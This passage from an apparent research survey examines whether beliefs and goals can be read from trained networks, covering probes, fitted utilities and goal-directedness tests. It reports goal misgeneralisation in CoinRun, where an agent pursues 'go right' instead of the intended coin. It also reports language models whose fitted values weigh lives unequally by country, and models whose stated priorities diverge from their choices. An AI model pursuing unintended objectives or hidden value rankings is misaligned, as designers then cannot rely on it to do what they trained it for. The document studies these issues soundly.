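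At every noise level, the transformers first reduced their activations to about ten dimensions. The activations stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually expanded and recovered the lost information. A partly trained network can therefore have decodable beliefs that are systematically wrong because they leave out the correlations. Recurrent networks also tended to form separate representations, though this was less clear in larger networks.

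Two of the five processes, called Bloch Walks, have no ordinary hidden states, and their state is instead a vector whose coordinates need not be probabilities. Linear maps recovered these vectors as well as they recovered the Mess3 beliefs. Training on prediction therefore favours whatever summary of the past best predicts the future, and that summary is a probability distribution over hidden states only for some processes. An observer could still call the summary a belief by attributing a different model to the network, because an ordinary hidden process with infinitely many states can generate any data.

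Networks that learn to act for reward may keep less information about the correct Bayesian beliefs. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would bring in POMDPs. During training, the networks' states came to carry more information about the correct beliefs for variables that affected the best action, and less about those for other variables. The three-state machine for Sondik's problem was similarly selective.

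### From artificial tokens to text and numbers

In ordinary text, nobody knows the full set of hidden states, so there are no correct beliefs to compare with a probe's output. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) gets around this by adding a hidden state to the text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents, and at each token Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, set by the hidden state, which subtly affected the choice of words. The eight directions formed a ring. At each token, the hidden state stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone.

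The best probe explained 49% of the variation in the beliefs of an ideal observer. The probe's most probable state was correct for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. The ideal observer had an advantage because it used the exact word probabilities of the model that generated the text.

Most of this success did not depend on learning how the hidden state moves. Jerpelea trained another transformer on text in which the state could jump to any of the other seven. On the original documents, a probe of this network still explained 41% of the variation. Recognising the eight styles of text from recent words is apparently enough to reach that figure. The first network's extra 8 percentage points are the best sign in the probe results that it had learned the ring. The average activations for the eight states provide separate evidence. Of the 2,520 possible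 ring orders, the true one fitted these averages best in the first network, but not in either of two control networks.

Larger models can also form something like a belief about data they did not specifically train on. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.2 model a list of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's next-number predictions closely matched that distribution. Its activations for distributions with different means lay along a smooth curve instead of a straight line, and probes could distinguish nine means with up to 99% accuracy.

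When the mean changed from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's predictions moved quickly to the new mean and temporarily became more spread out. An ideal observer who assumed a single fixed curve would have averaged all the numbers and, 100 numbers after the change, would still have expected a mean of about 336. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model is not an ideal Bayesian observer under the standard assumptions. But a Bayesian who thought the mean might change would also have moved quickly, and might also have adapted faster after each of several later changes, as the model did. As with the simpler machines, a mismatch with one set of assumptions about the data is evidence against attributing beliefs based on those assumptions, but it doesn't rule out beliefs based on others.

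### Present in the activations but not used

A probe can recover information that no later part of the network uses. To test whether a decoded belief affects the output, researchers change the relevant activations and check whether the output changes as the new belief would require. Sarfati and colleagues moved the activations for a mean of 300 towards those for 500. When they followed the curve along which the activations lie, the predicted mean shifted and the spread stayed close to its original value, but when they moved in a straight line, the predictions became much too spread out. The output therefore depends on these activations, but changing them as if the belief lay along a straight line produces a different belief from the intended one.

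Shifting a network's activations may change a probe's reading without affecting the network's output. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) tested ten language models on documents that switched between English and German every three sentences. Probes predicted from the activations how many sentences had passed since the last switch, with 84% to 96% accuracy. Shifting the activations in the right direction produced the intended probe reading 94.2% of the time. But one such shift affected the probability of an English or German continuation no more consistently than a shift related to a different variable. Its effect was larger than the other shift's in five of the models and smaller in the other five.

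The models' outputs did depend on their position in the switching schedule, so this information must have affected the outputs somehow. The experiment tested only one change of value, at one layer and one position in the sentence. It shows that a probe's reading can change without a matching change in the output, but it is weaker evidence that these models never use the information the probe found.

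*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares decoded beliefs with decisions in the most detail. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The hidden state is how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. The team compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2 9B, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other on the users' actual choices.

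| | Trained on Bayesian recommendations | Trained on users' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the ideal assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Error of the decoded belief before the final round (KL divergence) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Correct response to a changed belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement if a separate program chooses, using the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For the third row, the team replaced half of the model's activations with average activations for a particular preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, across 33 tokens and eight layers. The score is the average of two success rates, one for cases where the new belief should change the recommendation and one for cases where it shouldn't. A model whose recommendations never changed would score 0.5. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Changing the activations for a single token at a single layer also had almost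 no effect, which makes the null result of Zhang and Marin-Llobet less surprising.

Even in the model with the higher score, the belief could still be decoded in upper layers where changing it no longer affected the recommendation. Errors in the decoded belief also did not predict which of a model's policies would differ most from the ideal one. A program that calculates expected utilities from the second model's decoded beliefs makes better recommendations than the model itself (last row of the table), so the model doesn't fully use the information it has. This may be why it does worse than the first model. It is still somewhat sensitive to such beliefs, since its score rose from 0.52 to 0.61 when the team inserted average activations from the first model.

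Tsvilodub and colleagues also restricted attention to see how the first model gathers evidence. When the restriction allowed only round-by-round updating, the model's agreement with the ideal assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When it instead allowed the model to collect the evidence from all rounds at once, agreement fell only to 0.68. The model seems closer to the second method, like Piotrowski's much smaller networks, but neither method fully accounts for its performance.

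*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that interventions also changed decisions in a different setting. Amplifying the representation of the belief that a model had not acted on consistently shifted its final decision towards that belief. The decision sometimes flipped even when the text the model had already generated was kept fixed.

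### Criteria for belief in language models

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions, each a matter of degree, for counting a model's internal representation as belief-like. The representation should be mostly accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be well informed. It should be coherent, so it should not, for example, represent both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, meaning the same method of reading it works across subjects. And the model should use it when producing its output.

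The consistency equation differs from this list mainly in not requiring accuracy, so a system can satisfy it by reasoning correctly from a completely false model. Herrmann and Levinstein need some expectation of accuracy because they are looking for an unknown representation among billions of numbers, and it would be hard to recognise otherwise. In the experiments described here, the networks had usually been trained on the process that the beliefs were about, so the two approaches seldom disagree. They could disagree about the Mess3 transformer if its tokens came from another source, as they would about the coin counter with alternating inputs.

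Coherence requires care, because a probe can supply it. The flight experiment's probes always output probabilities that add up to 1, whatever the activations contain. A better test is that the order of the rounds should not matter to a Bayesian in that task, and shuffling them made no significant difference to either model's recommendations. Another test follows from the fact that a Bayesian cannot expect to change their mind in a particular direction. In state (3, 2), the coin counter gives probability 0.6 to +1. After another +1 this would rise to 0.667, and after a −1 it would fall to 0.5, and the average is

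0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* and found violations. They concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a prompt in a Bayesian way. The violations rule out exact Bayesian updating on such data under any fixed model, so they are stronger evidence against Bayesian learning than Llama's quick adjustment to a new mean.

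Probes that try to read whether a model takes a statement to be true have mainly had trouble with uniformity. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes which worked well on ordinary statements failed on simple negations of them. Such a probe may have learned something that only correlates with truth in its training examples. Even in Llama's number task, a probe that could distinguish two neighbouring means did progressively worse on means further away. The representation there is orderly but curved, so failure to transfer may sometimes reflect a bad probe rather than a missing belief.

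Murray Shanahan raises a more general objection in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He argues that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others, and that belief in the full sense requires being able to check one's words against the world. The results on hidden states answer this only in part. They show that predicting tokens can involve tracking their hidden causes, but in ordinary text the relevant cause is often the writer. To predict the next sentence of an essay by someone who thinks the earth is flat, a model has to track what the writer thinks. A probe might find that the model has an accurate belief about the writer's views without revealing anything the model itself takes to be true about the earth. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth can still help a model predict well, so whether a model does it is an empirical question.

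One can also test for belief using only a model's outputs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) infers a single degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and checks whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. It does for highly capable models, and this predictability generally increases with capability. By Dennett's standard, that is good evidence of belief, since one number replaces many separate facts about how the model responds. It is not evidence that the degree of belief follows Bayes' rule, and a model could pass this test even if a probe could not read the number from any single place in its activations.

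## Can goals be identified in trained neural networks?

A model's beliefs predict its actions only in combination with a goal. For a trained network, the obvious candidate is the *training reward*, which its designers usually know. But the training reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the network's weights, and the finished network can run without ever receiving it. The network's goal may instead mean its *behavioural objective*, the reward that best describes what the trained network does, or an *internal goal*, something inside the network that represents an outcome and directs the network's actions towards that outcome. These three can differ even in a simple video game.

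### The coin at the end of the level

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on many different levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the network still dealt with the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the network keeps its abilities in a new situation but its behaviour there serves a different objective from the one its designers intended.

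In the training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the far right were the same event, so a reward for either would have reinforced the same behaviour. The observer of the delivery robot faced the same ambiguity, but here it also affects what the network learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training then tends to favour whichever objective is easier to learn. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the network went for the coin far more reliably. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the network to find coins anywhere.

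"Go right" describes the original network well but not perfectly. Although the coin had always been at the end in training, the network missed it less often than a policy that couldn't see the coin would have. Another experiment distinguished "go right" from "go to the wall" by letting the character pass through the end wall. The character kept going in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

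This network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and helps to train the actor. The critic's output measures how good the situation is, which makes it a plausible candidate for an internal goal, but finding such a quantity inside a system is not enough to show that the system's actions pursue it. Although the training reward was for the coin, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the wall was passable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running right.

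In another experiment, they trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. It isn't clear that this was a mistake, because nothing in the network's training determined whether colour or shape mattered. Levine points out that no existing theory predicts an agent's effective utility function from its training, and that such a theory would be an important advance in AI safety.

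### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Language models go through several training stages with different objectives, so an observer has no single training reward to work from. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, started from the models' choices instead. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented each pair in both orders.

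They then fitted a random utility model. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

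The fit improved steadily with scale across 23 models. Larger models also violated transitivity (by preferring x to y, y to z, and z to x) less often. The largest models did so in less than 1% of triples, compared with the quarter expected if every choice were made by coin toss. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, which expected utility theory requires them to equal.

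This is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because 1,000 fitted numbers summarise the choices between 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense, and that some of the values are disturbing. For instance, they calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That ratio is less direct than it sounds. It comes from fitted curves of the form

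U(N) = a × ln N + b

where N is the number of lives and the constants differ by country. If two countries have the same a, a ratio of ten to one requires their values of b to differ by a × ln 10, or 2.3a. When a is small, which means that the model's choices depend little on the number of lives, even a slight lean towards one country produces a large ratio.

It is also unclear whose values the fitted utilities describe. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as particular American politicians and fitted utilities to its answers. The correlation between utilities was 0.98 for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. One network can therefore produce very different rankings depending on the persona its prompt assigns. A ranking fitted without an assigned persona describes how the model answers by default, and an observer needs further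 evidence to treat it as a goal the network has in all circumstances.

### When the wording or the order changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one country in each pair, it ranked lives in some countries above lives in others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

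The two results are compatible, since a person who sincerely has no preference may still lean one way when forced to choose, and a person with a bias may hide it by choosing the neutral answer. But the neutral answers undermine the description of the ranking as a deeply held value. Khan and colleagues also gave five models survey questions on social attitudes. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries.

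Mazeika and colleagues had tested their own method for this kind of instability. They changed the questions' language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and inserted the questions into long software engineering logs. The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. But all of these variations kept the forced choice between two outcomes, which Khan and colleagues removed.

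The order of the options mattered in some comparisons, and Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It took the money in either order when the sum was $10,000, and the car in either order when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders treats always picking the first option as an even split, and utilities fitted to these averages predicted the models' other choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

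This reply can be tested, because it implies that order should matter only when the options are nearly equal in value. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a pattern that could fit it. In a test of 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, several model families often changed their answer when the options were reordered and the time horizon was one to five years. The paper concludes that a model whose choice flips in this way is responding to surface form and has no preference. But one would also expect indifference at intermediate horizons. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by raising one of the rewards, as with the car, and checking whether the choice becomes stable.

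Allowing a neutral answer can also make a model look more consistent. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models, once from the model's abstract comparisons of the values and once from its choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose one value. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, since this removed its weakest preferences from the ranking. But when models could give those answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they declined to choose so often that few choices were left to base a ranking on. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that the gap between what models say they value and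 what they choose depends heavily on how the models are asked.

### From preferences to performance

A fitted utility that describes a goal should predict more than answers to further questions of the same kind. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, these questions are still about preferences, and the answers have no consequences.

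Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, which predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing this promise.

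| What the experimenters compared | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for maximum effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

Promising the models their preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to their writing, although they could clearly have written better, because a direct appeal made them do so. The models may not have believed the promise. As with the woman and her umbrella, an observer can explain the behaviour by a missing desire or a missing belief. The last row counts somewhat against the second explanation, since harmful consequences lowered the quality of the work, so the models were not ignoring the text about consequences. But a model may react to a harmful phrase as its safety training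 encourages, without believing that the harm will occur. Zhou and Ackerman conclude only that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes have any value as incentives.

Strategic games give a similar result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions with their choices in three social dilemmas. The models appeared to care more about others and the environment when questioned directly than when playing, and in the games they favoured their own payoff more strongly than the fitted preferences predicted. However, choices in one game helped predict choices in another. Some tendencies therefore carry over, but mainly between situations of the same kind.

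### Separating costs from beliefs

Inferring a goal from decisions under uncertainty requires knowing the beliefs behind them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a patient's details and, to measure its beliefs, asked for the probability of a disease. Separately, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the penalties for a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions, assuming Boltzmann mistakes.

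Suppose the penalty is 4 for missing a disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for deferring. If the probability of disease is 0.3, the expected penalty is 0.7 for diagnosing it, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so deferring is best. At a probability of 0.6, the expected penalty for diagnosing the disease falls to 0.4, so diagnosing is best. A model that diagnosed the disease at 0.3 would have to have different penalties.

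The table shows the percentage of decisions that were optimal for the model's stated probabilities under different sets of costs. For the last column, Yamin and colleagues added the model's stated probability to the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its decisions | Costs inferred when the prompt repeats its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 74.6 | 100.0 |
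| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 82.2 | 86.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2 | 73.1 | 94.5 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8 | 61.3 | 85.0 |

The inferred costs describe the decisions much better than the models' own accounts of their priorities. Part of this success is easy to achieve, because in some of the tests the models almost always deferred. A deferral cost near zero explains such behaviour perfectly, much as a desire to stay where it is explains why a lectern doesn't move.

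The method also depends on the model acting on the probabilities it states. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random noise to these probabilities barely changed the results. A systematic distortion would be harder to notice. If a model acted on odds twice as high as those it stated, its choices to diagnose or rule out a disease would make it seem to weigh a missed disease, relative to a false alarm, twice as heavily as it really did.

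The last column gives a sharper test, in which the prompt repeats the probability each model stated. If the models were already acting on that probability, repeating it should change nothing. It changed the inferred costs substantially and made the models more willing to commit to a diagnosis. Either the models had not been using the probability they stated, or their priorities depend on whether the prompt mentions probabilities. Neither possibility fits a fixed goal combined with a separate belief.

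Yamin and colleagues also used the inferred costs to forecast what would happen when they changed the prompt. When they told the models to adopt particular costs, the forecast improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. This rose to 0.91 when they recalculated the improvement with costs fitted to the new decisions, but that calculation relied on decisions they had already seen. When they instead gave the models accurate probabilities, the forecast was not useful, with a correlation of −0.26.

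### Trying hard at an assigned task

Language models usually receive their goals from a user, and one can ask how fully they pursue them. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* measures this with a ratio:

(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

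One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block that is 0.8 cm, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 cm. The researchers first had the model only estimate block heights and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder who makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. If this builder's towers averaged 18 cm, randomly stacked towers 15 cm and the model's towers 17 cm, the model would score (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 2/3.

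Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build the towers while some of its actions went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia text interrupted it. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took the tests in spring 2025, and most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Each model's scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that they measure a general tendency. But combining several skills may itself be a skill, in which case a low score would partly reflect a missing ability. The score is also calculated for a given goal, so it can't show whether the model has any other goal.

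A network's response to irrelevant objects can be evidence about its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grid mazes where it sees the whole map and has to reach a marked square. Rotating or reflecting the maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as "go right". When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

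Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a network that was rewarded only for opening chests. They trained it where keys were scarce, and when keys were plentiful it sought out more than it could use. In both cases, "collect keys" explains some behaviour that the official goal does not. It explains only a small part of the language model's behaviour, since 97% of the model's moves in the maze with the useless key were still optimal.

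### Plans and goals inside the network

None of these tests shows how a network arrives at its actions. A network that reaches the goal may be searching for a route, or it may have learned a large collection of reactions that happen to work. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The training was *model-free*, meaning that the designers gave the network neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

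The researchers first trained probes to read concepts relevant to planning from the network's activations. They then examined how the decoded plans formed and found that the process closely resembled a search that works forwards and backwards at the same time and extends several routes in parallel. Finally, they altered the representations of the plans and confirmed that this changed the network's behaviour. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra computation, which one would expect if the network used that computation to plan.

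This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, for the same reason as with beliefs. It also counts against Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores its reward. But the network may represent a plan, such as a box's route, without representing the goal of getting boxes onto the marked squares. The preference for those squares could be built into the way the search runs, as a thermostat's setting is built into the position of its contact.

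Evidence about goals inside language models is weaker so far. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports that probes recovered a rough, nonlinearly encoded map of the grid mazes from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map, which helps to explain its mistakes, because a wrong turn in the maze may be correct on the map. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the activations contained more of the map and of its longer-term plan, and afterwards they contained more about its next move. But the prompt gives the location of the marked square, so the activations would be expected to contain that location however the model used it. For this to count as a representation of a goal, changing it would have to redirect the model's actions,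 and a similar change to the represented position of a useless object should have little effect.

Mazeika and colleagues found that linear probes could predict an outcome's fitted utility from a model's activations, and that in larger models the predictions were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. They take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. The probes may instead be detecting something more general, such as how good most people would consider the outcome. This is hard to rule out because different large models have similar utilities. A useful control would be to prompt the model to answer as a particular politician and check whether the probe's reading changes along with the choices. Raising or lowering the represented utility would be a better test, because the model's choices should change if that utility guides them.

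### Summary, prediction and mechanism

There is good evidence that the utilities fitted to forced choices summarise the tested behaviour. High accuracy on questions left out of the fitting extends this summary to more questions in the same format, but not to ratings with a neutral option or to the effort a model puts into an essay. Someone who plans to let a model choose between pairs of options in that format still has good reason to consult the utilities.

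To predict behaviour in a new situation, an observer must commit to a goal before changing the situation. The passable wall in CoinRun was a good test because "go right" and "go to the wall" implied different behaviour there. The inferred medical costs did moderately well on such a test when the prompt specified new costs, but failed when the prompt supplied better probabilities. Measures that score how well a goal fits existing behaviour, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, do not replace these tests, because "reach the coin" would have scored as well as "reach the end" on the original levels.

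Establishing a network's mechanism requires intervening on the network itself, and of the systems described here, only the evidence for the Sokoban network's plans clearly meets that standard. Even knowing the mechanism doesn't establish what the goal is. If the marked squares in every training level had also been the only red ones, the network might plan routes to marked squares or to red squares, and the search would look the same in both cases. An experimenter would have to build a level where the two differ, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, and then read the plan to see which squares it leads to.
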